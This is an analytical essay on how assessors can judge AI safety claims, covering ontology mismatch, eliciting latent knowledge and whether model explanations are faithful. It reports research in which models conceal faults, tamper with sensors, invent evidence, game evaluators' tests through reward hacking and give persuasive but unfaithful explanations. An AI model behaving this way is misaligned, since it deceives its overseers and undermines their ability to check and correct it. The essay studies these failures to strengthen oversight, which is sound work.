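Some people object that existing words are enough, because longer descriptions can always replace new words, and nobody can understand what they can't describe. One reply is that long descriptions are too cumbersome. That is a good reason to think new words are convenient, but not that they let people understand anything a patient reader couldn't understand from existing words.

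Others expect the problem to disappear as models grow, since larger models are much better at human tasks such as writing poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models may seem to converge with humans as they approach human ability, but probably won't as they surpass it. They add that people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes transforms a model's answer. This second point is weaker, because the cause could be a fault in the model rather than a concept it has learned.

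A third group would rather map every circuit in the network. Hewitt and colleagues object that scientists have mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand it in any meaningful way.

Coining a word also has a more modest benefit, which Hewitt and colleagues seek by adding a small M to "sentiment". The researchers at the chemical plant could do the same and call their score "conceal_M" instead of "intent to conceal". But as Hewitt and colleagues say, being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. After reading "conceal_M" in reports for a few months, the plant's manager might think she understood the concept when she had only become used to the word.

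### Learning by conversation

The grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's solutions but could not ask about them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond, to find out why it rejected their plans. In 2025, Been Kim and several colleagues proposed a similar approach for language models, called "agentic interpretability", in which the model teaches the user through dialogue.

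A conversation has advantages over a fixed set of examples. The plant's assessor could ask the model for a high-scoring and a low-scoring piece of code that differ in only one respect. She could propose a definition and ask for a counterexample. If she misunderstood, the model could try a different explanation.

The difficulty is that the teacher is also the system being assessed. If AlphaZero's advice were bad, players could find out by playing on from the position and losing. But the plant's model could give the assessor a clear and satisfying but wrong account of its score, either because it lacks accurate access to its own activations or because it is concealing something.

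She could guard against this by being tested without the model. After the lessons, she would predict the score for code reviews the model had not discussed with her, and the researchers would check her answers against the activations. Accurate predictions would show that she had learned something true about the score, whatever the model's reasons for teaching it.

### From solving puzzles to judging safety claims

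If the assessor passes this examination, she can recognise the kind of review that gets a high score, much as the grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's moves. But she still cannot tell whether a low score means that the model is not concealing faults.

In both cases the student's mark measures agreement with the machine. This is a sensible goal in chess, since AlphaZero plays better than any human. It would be a poor goal for the plant's model, because the assessor has to question that model's judgement. If the score partly tracks "not worth mentioning", an engineer who mastered the concept might start to think the same faults aren't worth mentioning, which would make him worse at his job despite a very good exam result.

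Assessors also need to know where a concept stops working. In the bishop puzzle, the queen sacrifice wins if Black has moved one pawn and loses otherwise. Someone could learn to play the sacrifice in the right positions without knowing that it depends on the pawn, but they couldn't then object when another player tried it in the wrong position. Assessors need to be able to raise that kind of objection. Explaining, predicting, challenging and revising a safety case all require more than recognising examples, and Schut and colleagues did not set out to test these abilities.

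Testing for these concepts would require answers that somebody can check. A chess game has a final result, and hospital records contain the patient's sex. The engineers at the plant can check answers only about the kinds of fault they think to introduce deliberately, so a gas leak might be the first clear evidence of a fault that nobody foresaw.

The chess researchers also had more choice than an assessor has. They started with a large number of concepts, discarded nearly all of them, and taught some of those that another network had been able to learn. The grandmasters could fail to learn a concept without consequence, but an assessor has to deal with whichever concept the safety claim depends on. The success rate of eight concepts in 13 came after heavy selection, with some of the best players alive as students, so it is weak evidence about whether an assessor could learn the concept she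 needs.

She may also have to learn it more than once. AlphaZero's network stayed the same while the grandmasters studied it, but the company might retrain its model several times a year, and each time the score could start tracking something slightly different. A quick test on fresh reviews would show whether her predictions still held. If they didn't, she would need new lessons before she could sign anything, and the plant would have to keep using its old reviewer, or none, until she finished.

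## Stating safety claims in human words when the model's ontology differs

An assessor who cannot learn a model's concepts might instead state the safety claim in ordinary words and look for whatever in the model corresponds to them. But the model may contain nothing that does. Ontology mismatch occurs when the terms of a human claim do not map cleanly onto the model's representation of the world.

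Safety claims depend on words that are especially prone to this problem. "Harm" groups burns, poisonings and ruined livelihoods because people care about all of them, but a model can predict gas concentrations precisely without using that category. "Deceive" usually implies that a speaker believes one thing and intends a listener to believe another. A model might represent what its reader will conclude without representing anything that works like an intention. "Under human control" concerns what would happen if operators tried to intervene, and its meaning becomes unclear when the model's advice affects whether they want to.

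### Ontological crises

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an early form of the problem, in which an agent replaces the ontology that gave its goal meaning. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as definite objects, or at all. The agent then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan.

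De Blanc proposes translating the goal. Let U give the value of each state in the old ontology, and let φ match each state x in the new ontology to a state in the old one. The agent can then value new states by

U(φ(x))

When no single old state fits, φ assigns probabilities to several. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map in the opposite direction and requires that each ontology can simulate the other. If the agent translates a state, predicts the effect of an action and translates the result back, it should get roughly what it would have predicted without translating. The agent should also expect similar observations under either ontology.

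He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then updated to five cells. De Blanc's program matched each new end with the old one and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end.

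This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the end of the corridor in both ontologies. The translation is less clear if the goal is to stand in the third cell from the left. In the old corridor, that cell is also next to the right-hand end, but in the new corridor, the third cell is in the middle and a different cell is next to the end. Using the same numbers, the translation gives the cell next to the end a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, but the original goal doesn't settle which cell the agent's designer would have wanted.

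A safety claim works like De Blanc's utility function U. It sorts the states in a human ontology into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so people can apply it to a model's states only if they can map those states to the human ones. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also requires someone to write out both ontologies in full, which nobody can do for a language model or for the way people use the word "deceive".

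### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes a similar difficulty for an AI system that tries to serve a person. People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, a woman may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if she will never find out. Merely believing that the friend is happy would not satisfy her wish.

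Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns a person's values by asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds. She ranks worlds low if the pictures show mass graves, but higher if the worlds have mass graves that the pictures don't show. The system may conclude that she objects to genocide only when it appears in the news. Similarly, a model trained on assessors' ratings of harm could learn to avoid only the harm that assessors notice.

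The system should therefore pursue what the person cares about, instead of her impression of it. But what she cares about may not exist, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The AI system's predictions may be wrong if it uses her model of the world, but her values may not refer to anything in its own model.

Many words do have a counterpart in the model's ontology. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and even an alien could learn about other trees by studying one. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, such words are common. Before relying on a claim about deception, people would have to find out whether "deceive" has a counterpart, like "tree", or has none, like "ghost". If it has one, they would also have to find it.

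### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows that people can have trouble getting an answer from a model even about something as familiar as a diamond. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and chooses one whose predicted video people would approve of. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place.

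The system presumably has to represent the theft or the tampering somewhere to predict this video correctly. This is latent knowledge, meaning that the model represents it but does not report it, and the people questioning the model cannot observe it. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal representations.

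People cannot supply the right answers for the complicated cases. They can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in the others. The difficulty is that at least two reporters would do perfectly in training. Write z for the predictor's internal state, and x for the actions and the video, which people can see:

direct translator: answer = T(z)

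human simulator: answer = H(x)

The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer that people understand. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. Both reporters give the same answer in every training case, and so get the same training score, because people chose cases in which they could tell what had happened. The reporters differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to detect. The translator then answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people make occasional mistakes in the training answers, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

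Christiano and colleagues tried to separate the two reporters with better data. A person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the case correctly. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people new tricks, but the predictor might still learn facts about the vault that would require far more computing power to discover through research people could follow. People might even adopt the predictor's whole model of the world, but if nothing in that model corresponded to "diamond" or "robber", they could no longer answer the question.

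Another approach is to penalise the simulator for how it works inside. A preference for simple reporters might eliminate it, because it has to contain a model of human reasoning. But a translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's ontology moves further from the human one, for instance from solid objects to atoms, while the simulator stays about the same size, so the simulator would eventually be the simpler of the two.

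The developer could also favour reporters that rely on early steps in the predictor's computation, since the predictor might represent the theft before it computes whether the video will show it. This fails if the thief starts by making the camera show the diamond permanently, because the predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft will happen.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that will still work for models far more capable than people. Ordinary training might usually produce translators anyway. But a developer who relied on this in a safety case would need evidence for it. Good answers in cases people can check would not be enough, because either kind of reporter is equally likely to give them.

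### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what influences what, and some of the variables are decisions or rewards. For a model that reviews code, the main variables would be:

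- Y, whether the code has a fault
- X, the information the model receives
- D, the model's answer
- E, the evaluator's best guess about Y
- U, the reward, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise

Arrows run from X to D and from both D and E to U. If the evaluator cannot observe Y, the reward cannot depend on it directly, so there is no arrow from Y to U.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer the model considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call may be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems a promising way to train for honesty.

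The impossibility theorem shows why this is not enough. Suppose the evaluator is always right in the training situations but wrong in at least one other situation. Suppose also that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. Then it may produce an agent that copies the evaluator's judgement instead of an honest one. The proof has five steps:

1. Take two possible goals, to give the most probable answer and to give the evaluator's answer.
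2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. An agent that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere therefore performs optimally in training.
4. Since the training strategy is indifferent between optimal agents, it may produce this one.
5. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives her answer even though its own beliefs favour another, so it is dishonest.

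The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict. Every optimal agent will then copy her judgement, because that earns the reward.

The proof's conclusion follows largely from its definitions. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training may produce either agent, so unsurprisingly they cannot be certain of getting the honest one. The theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't apply if developers have some way to favour honest agents, such as basing rewards on what interpretability tools find in the activations rather than on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future research but do not offer a solution.

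In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a way to favour honest answers by telling the model how reliable the feedback is. They cite evidence that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and that strong models can correct some, but not all, of a weaker teacher's errors. In one experiment, a small model checked answers to one-digit additions and could earn rewards for accepting wrong ones. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator would be swayed.

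The researchers then described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a description they had never used in training. The model accepted 22% of the wrong answers, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. But the results varied widely, and in three of nine training runs the model did not overcome its tendency to agree. The method also depends on describing a better evaluator in human words, so it would work only if the model connected those words with what people mean by them.

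Ontology mismatch is an additional problem. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the model share a set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Without these assumptions, even an honest model might have no honest answer. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model". A developer who got around the theorem would still have to show that the model's concept of a "fault" matched the engineers' concept.

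### Linear translation between ontologies

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a way to connect the two ontologies, starting with the evaluator's mistakes. In an earlier experiment, an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, but people watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If researchers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her approval as approval of grasping, instead of rewarding what the hand actually did.

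Lang and Forré describe each episode by how strongly certain features are present, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The person values each feature by an amount R₁, R₂ and so on, and the value of the episode is

λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

She gives feedback according to the strengths she believes are present, ε₁, ε₂ and so on:

feedback = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

Researchers who know her beliefs can use her feedback to work out what she values, but more than one answer may fit. Suppose the two features are "ball grasped" and "hand near ball", and she always believes that both are present or neither is. The researchers can then learn only the sum R₁ + R₂ from her feedback. They cannot tell what she would think of a hand that is near the ball but not grasping it until they show her an episode in which she believes this happened.

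Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore let researchers use a different set of features, as long as a linear map translates them into the person's own and fits her beliefs about what she observes. They suggest obtaining these features from a large pretrained model. The translation would express each human feature as a weighted sum of the model's features, for example

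fault = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Sparse autoencoders also use linear maps to get from a model's activations to features people can interpret, which makes the proposal more plausible. But the proposal is still theoretical, and it relies on the strong assumptions that the person has a fixed set of features whose values simply add up and that the same weights work in every situation.

A linear translation could fail in the chemical plant example. A shut valve and a running heater may each be harmless alone but burst a pipe together. No weighted sum of "valve shut" and "heater on" is 0 in the harmless cases and 1 in the dangerous one. The translation would work only if the model had a separate feature for the combination.

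The researchers also need examples to find the weights. If the examples include only cases that people can judge, the weights may give the right answer in those cases but track what an engineer would believe in cases people can't judge, which would bring back the ambiguity between translator and simulator.

### A claims tree for the chemical plant

The plant's safety case includes the claim that the model does not conceal faults it has recognised. The developer's score predicts omissions, but nobody can tell whether it tracks concealment. The developer could avoid interpreting this score by dividing the claim differently. Anyone can see whether a report mentions a fault by reading it, so the researchers need to look inside the model only to find out whether it recognised the fault.

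Suppose they train a probe on code with and without planted faults, which gives a new score, r, for every line of code. They could then argue as follows:

- Top claim: in use at the plant, the model reports every fault it recognises.
  - Correspondence claim: whenever the model recognises a fault in a line, r is above 4 for that line.
  - Trial claim: whenever r was above 4 for a line during the trial, the report mentioned a fault there.
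  - Carry-over claim: this link between r and the reports will also hold in use.

The top claim follows if the other three are true. The assessor can check the trial claim against the records. For the carry-over claim, she needs evidence that the plant's future code will resemble the code in the trial, and a commitment to repeat the trial if the developer retrains the model.

A correspondence claim is a claim in a safety case that something measured inside a model matches what people mean by a word or phrase, here "recognised fault". The developer's original safety case inferred from a low score that there was no concealment, but it didn't state the correspondence claim behind that inference, so the assessor had no specific claim to challenge.

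The argument requires r to be high whenever the model recognises a fault, but r can also be high at other times. The researchers could make the correspondence claim trivially true by lowering the threshold until r exceeded it on every line. But the trial claim would then be false, because the reports do not mention a fault in every line. There may be no threshold at which both claims are true.

The planted faults alone cannot establish the correspondence claim, because the engineers know about all of them. "This line is faulty" and "an engineer would call this line faulty" therefore fit the training examples equally well. If r tracks what an engineer would say, it will stay low for a fault that the model has recognised but an engineer would miss. The model could then leave that fault out of its report and still meet every condition the trial measured.

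### Evidence for the correspondence claim

The assessor should first decide what she means by "recognised". She might count a fault as recognised if the model uses information about it, for example to predict the alarm it would set off, write a repair or choose a test that would expose it. Without such a definition, the developer could explain away any unfavourable result by saying that the model had not really recognised the fault.

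Cases with known answers are more informative if engineers would get them wrong. The plant could use old revisions that its engineers approved but that turned out years later to be faulty. If the model predicts the resulting failure and r is high, r probably does not just track the engineers' opinion. The researchers would have to make sure the model had not read about these faults in training. As in the vault example, one engineer could also hide faults that her colleagues fail to find. Both kinds of test use only faults that people understand, so they provide little evidence about faults that depend on something no engineer knows.

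Researchers can also train models to have knowledge they do not report, then check whether a measurement finds it. Friedl and colleagues recommend such tests and cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). Finding the knowledge would be evidence for the measurement method, but the plant's model might represent its knowledge differently from a model built for the test.

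Interventions can show whether r has the effects that recognising a fault should have. If the researchers lower r on a faulty line, the model should stop predicting the alarm, stop suggesting a repair and rate the code as safer. If only the wording of the report changes, r is more likely to track "worth mentioning". A large intervention may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so small changes that produce the expected effects are better evidence.

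Agreement between methods is useful if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a probe and a natural language autoencoder each miss 10% of the faults that the model detects. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of them. If both learned from examples that reflect what engineers notice, they may miss exactly the same 10%, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. The assessor should ask how the researchers developed each method before she counts the second as confirmation of the first.

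### What would defeat it

One clear counterexample would refute the correspondence claim as stated. Suppose the model reads a new revision and correctly predicts that the pressure will pass the safe limit and set off an alarm, but r stays low for every line. By the assessor's definition, the model has recognised the fault, so the claim is false. The developer could weaken the claim to allow a small rate of misses, but would then have to weaken the top claim too.

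To look for a subtler failure, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing situations that are almost identical, except that people could detect the tampering in only one. The plant's researchers could write the same fault in two ways, one obvious and one disguised. If the model predicts the same alarm both times but r is high only for the obvious version, r tracks what people can see. The researchers could also add a comment in which a senior engineer wrongly calls a sound line faulty. If r rises but the model's prediction of the plant's behavior does not change, r probably tracks the engineer's opinion.

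However, a model that can anticipate such comparisons might give consistent answers without being honest. Christiano and colleagues raise this possibility for a reporter trained with a reward for consistency. This is less of a concern for r if researchers never train the model on it, so they should use r for testing and not as a reward.

The word "fault" may also have several counterparts in the model. One representation might cover timing errors and another might cover wrong sensor limits, with nothing that combines them. The researchers could then use a separate score and correspondence claim for each representation, but they would have to show that the scores together covered every kind of fault. A kind of fault that nobody thought of would be missing from both the scores and the tests.

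The model may also have no counterpart for "fault" at all. It might predict temperatures and pressures accurately without distinguishing a fault from an intended change. A probe could still find a direction that separates the planted faults from sound code, because the two probably differ in many ways, but interventions might show that the direction has no effect on the model's predictions. The developer would then have to drop "recognised fault" from the claim and refer to something the model does represent, such as a predicted pressure above the limit.

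Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal distinctions are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones and may not even look like concepts. The correspondence might then hold for pumps and valves, fail for network timeouts and be unclear for the rest. The assessor could accept a claim limited to pumps and valves if the plant could ensure that the model reviewed no other code.

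### Three ways to word the top claim

The developer can choose how much the top claim depends on a correspondence between human concepts and the model's. The claim can refer to an outcome people can observe, an internal state of the model, or a measurement that nobody has interpreted.

| Wording | Example | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable outcome | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 revisions that the model approves will cause a gas release | Residents understand it, and it needs no interpretation of the model | Rare failures take a very long time to measure |
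| Internal state | The model reports every fault it recognises | It could cover kinds of fault that nobody has tested | It depends on a correspondence claim |
| Named measurement | In the trial, r never exceeded 4 for a line unless the report mentioned a fault there | An assessor can check it exactly | It does not state what r has to do with safety |

The outcome wording is closest to what people care about. A record without failures can support it, but only if the record is very long. If n independent revisions cause no release, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 revisions without a release. At ten revisions a week, this would take almost 58 years, and the model and the plant would change many times before then. Simulated revisions would be quicker, but they would include only the kinds of fault that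 somebody thought to simulate.

An outcome claim must also refer to the right outcome. "No gas alarm will go off" is easier to check than "no gas will escape", but it would also be true if faulty code had disabled the alarm. Similarly, de Blanc objects to defining an agent's goal only by its observations, because the agent may interfere with whatever produces them. To support the claim that no gas will escape, the plant could use gas detectors that the control software cannot access.

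The internal-state wording is attractive because it implies more than the tests directly show. If the model reports every fault it recognises, this should include faults that no engineer has imagined. But that benefit depends on the correspondence claim holding for those faults too, and people have the least evidence about them. The familiar words can hide this dependence. A resident who reads that the model "reports every fault it recognises" will probably think of an honest colleague, and won't know that "recognises" means a score above 4.

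Wording the claim as a measurement avoids that misunderstanding. It also lets researchers refer to something they can locate but not interpret. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, describes an approach to distinguishing predictions that the diamond will really stay in place from predictions that it will only appear to. A method that detected anomalies in the model's internal activity could show that the model was not working as it had in trusted cases, without identifying what had changed. The plant could suspend the model whenever the method detected an anomaly.

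But a measurement gives the plant's manager a reason to use the model only if a further claim links the measurement to a gas release. If that link is statistical, it is only as good as the cases in which people observed both the measurement and the outcome. If it depends on what the model recognises, it still requires the correspondence claim.

A safety case can use all three wordings at different levels. The developer could put the gas release in the top claim, the statement about recognised faults in the middle, and the measurement at the bottom. The middle level would also include the assessor's definition of "recognised" and the kinds of fault for which the tests support the statement. If a later test defeated the correspondence claim, the manager would know which part of the case had failed. She could then check whether the gas detectors, the engineers' review and the record of past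 revisions could support the top claim without that part.

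## Explanations that inform and explanations that only persuade

Even when a developer words a safety claim carefully, someone has to explain to the assessor why the evidence supports it. An explanation written by the model she is assessing may convince her even if it is wrong.

An explanation of a model's behaviour is faithful if it describes what produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. The user then expects it to say that starfish swim too. If the model says they don't, its explanation misled her about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

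Suppose the plant's model leaves a timing fault out of a report and, when asked why, writes that a second sensor would catch the delay. An engineer would think this is a good reason. The researchers delete the second sensor from the code, and the model still leaves out the fault. It reports the fault only after they delete a comment in which a senior engineer approved the line. The comment had caused the omission, even though the explanation was plausible and the sensor might have caught the delay. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the comment, but it would not have reassured anyone.

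Researchers can't directly observe how a model reached an answer, so they estimate an explanation's faithfulness with indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions vary between tasks and models, and calls validating these measures an open problem.

### Why approval selects for plausibility

Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward comes from a second model trained to predict how people would judge an answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models makes the models' explanations plausible at the expense of faithfulness.

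A simple formula shows why this matters more when the explainer knows more than the reader. Suppose her approval of an explanation is

approval = k × accuracy + clarity

where k measures how well she can detect inaccuracy. If k is large, the explanations that win her approval will mostly be accurate. If k is zero, training selects only for clarity, and accuracy gets no help at all.

As a model's knowledge moves beyond the reader's, k falls, and the clearer explanation may also be the less accurate one. An accurate account of the plant's score might need a concept that the assessor lacks, so it would seem obscure to her, while an inaccurate account in familiar words would seem clear. She could then prefer the inaccurate account even if nobody intended to deceive her.

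### Experiments on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. To help them decide, they were given a model's answer and its argument for it. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

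After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With a reward model based on general human preferences, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When evaluators judged programs, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some models had learned to invent supporting evidence, or to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators usually tried.

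These numbers are now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the original code and experiments and concludes that major bugs made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

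Other experiments also support the original claim, but their evidence about people is weaker. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and "paltering" (misleading someone with true statements).

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes harsher training that rewarded models only for changing a receiver's belief. One model went from about one invented claim per game to more than six against a stubborn receiver. The receivers were apparently language models too. A developer would be unlikely to choose this reward for a system that explains safety evidence, but rewarding explanations only for convincing assessors would be similar.

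### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in a position like the assessor's. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but could seldom solve the study's problems, taken from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 participants, and each group saw different explanations.

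| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| A case for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

The ratio is the second column divided by the third. A ratio of 1 would mean that a participant's acceptance was no evidence of whether the answer was right.

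Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided case persuade people without informing them, which is a stronger conclusion than their results support. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and they accepted more of the right ones. Only the one-sided case increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points, while the two-sided case reduced it by seven. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce either difference.

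More worryingly, participants said 83% of the time that the one-sided case helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided case afterwards, so it could hardly show how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

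Explanations can help much more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. With an explanation written by a language model, they got 72.5% right, and the share of AI errors they recovered from rose from 27.5% to 47.5%, which is still less than half. Explanations probably helped more here because LSAT questions contain the information needed to check an argument, whereas physics problems require knowledge that the reader may lack.

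The difference between checking and trusting also matters for citations, which can help readers who open them but mislead those who only count them. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

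### Persuasion on public issues

An AI system can also persuade people by arguing with them in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters.

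The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed them to human speed and shortened their messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

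An assessor's job differs in ways that should protect her from persuasion. The participants were online volunteers giving opinions on policy, which can't be checked against a correct answer, and half of their conversations lasted less than about 14 minutes. An assessor is there to find faults, and she can spend weeks on a case, ask for the raw data and consult colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI as possible targets of persuasion, but they did not test any.

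Participants who knew more about the issue were only a little better protected. The AI systems' advantage over humans was 5.4 points among them, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. An assessor who is an expert in control software may still know little about the plant's score.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that is too late to help if the assessor signs her report the same week. Limiting the length and speed of an AI system's explanations would be an easy precaution, although the experiment showed only that it reduces persuasion, not that it improves anyone's judgement.

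### "She is convinced, so she understands"

A developer might use the assessor's conviction as evidence of her understanding:

1. The assessor is competent and careful.
2. A competent, careful person is convinced by an explanation only if she can follow it and finds no flaw in it.
3. Anyone who can follow an explanation and finds no flaw in it understands what it explains.
4. Therefore, if the explanation convinces the assessor, she understands.

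Step 2 is doubtful because people respond so readily to an explanation's length and number of claims, although most of the evidence for this comes from non-experts. Step 3 is false even for an ideal reader.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The explanation is easy to follow and has no obvious flaw. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved, although a reader who understood its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

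The developer could repair step 3 by requiring the explanation to be faithful. But then the assessor would have to establish that it was faithful before anyone could infer that she understood, and she can't establish that just by being convinced. If she finds no flaw, that is good evidence that the explanation is faithful only if she would probably have noticed a flaw had there been one.

Her conviction therefore counts as evidence only to the extent that a faithful explanation is more likely to convince her than an unfaithful one. The table gives the equivalent ratios for right and wrong answers. The best ratio, 1.44, would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 59%. An expert might do far better than those participants, but a developer who wants to cite her conviction should measure how much better.

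### Testing by prediction

An explanation that conveys understanding should help its reader predict what the model will do in new cases. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics. A second model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, both with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated

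gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct and 0 if it makes no difference. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the most useful explanations removed about a third of the errors. The average was 0.43 on questions about diabetes but only 0.06 on moral dilemmas. For the models the researchers examined, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them.

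The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain, a little over 0.3, fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The models seem to have some special knowledge of themselves, but about nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons an outsider could have guessed. That may be enough for everyday questions, but it is less encouraging for a model with unfamiliar concepts, because an outsider could not guess its reasons well.

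*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test on people, who gained much less from explanations. Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Even so, the result should worry assessors, because participants felt they understood the model much better but were hardly better at predicting its answers.

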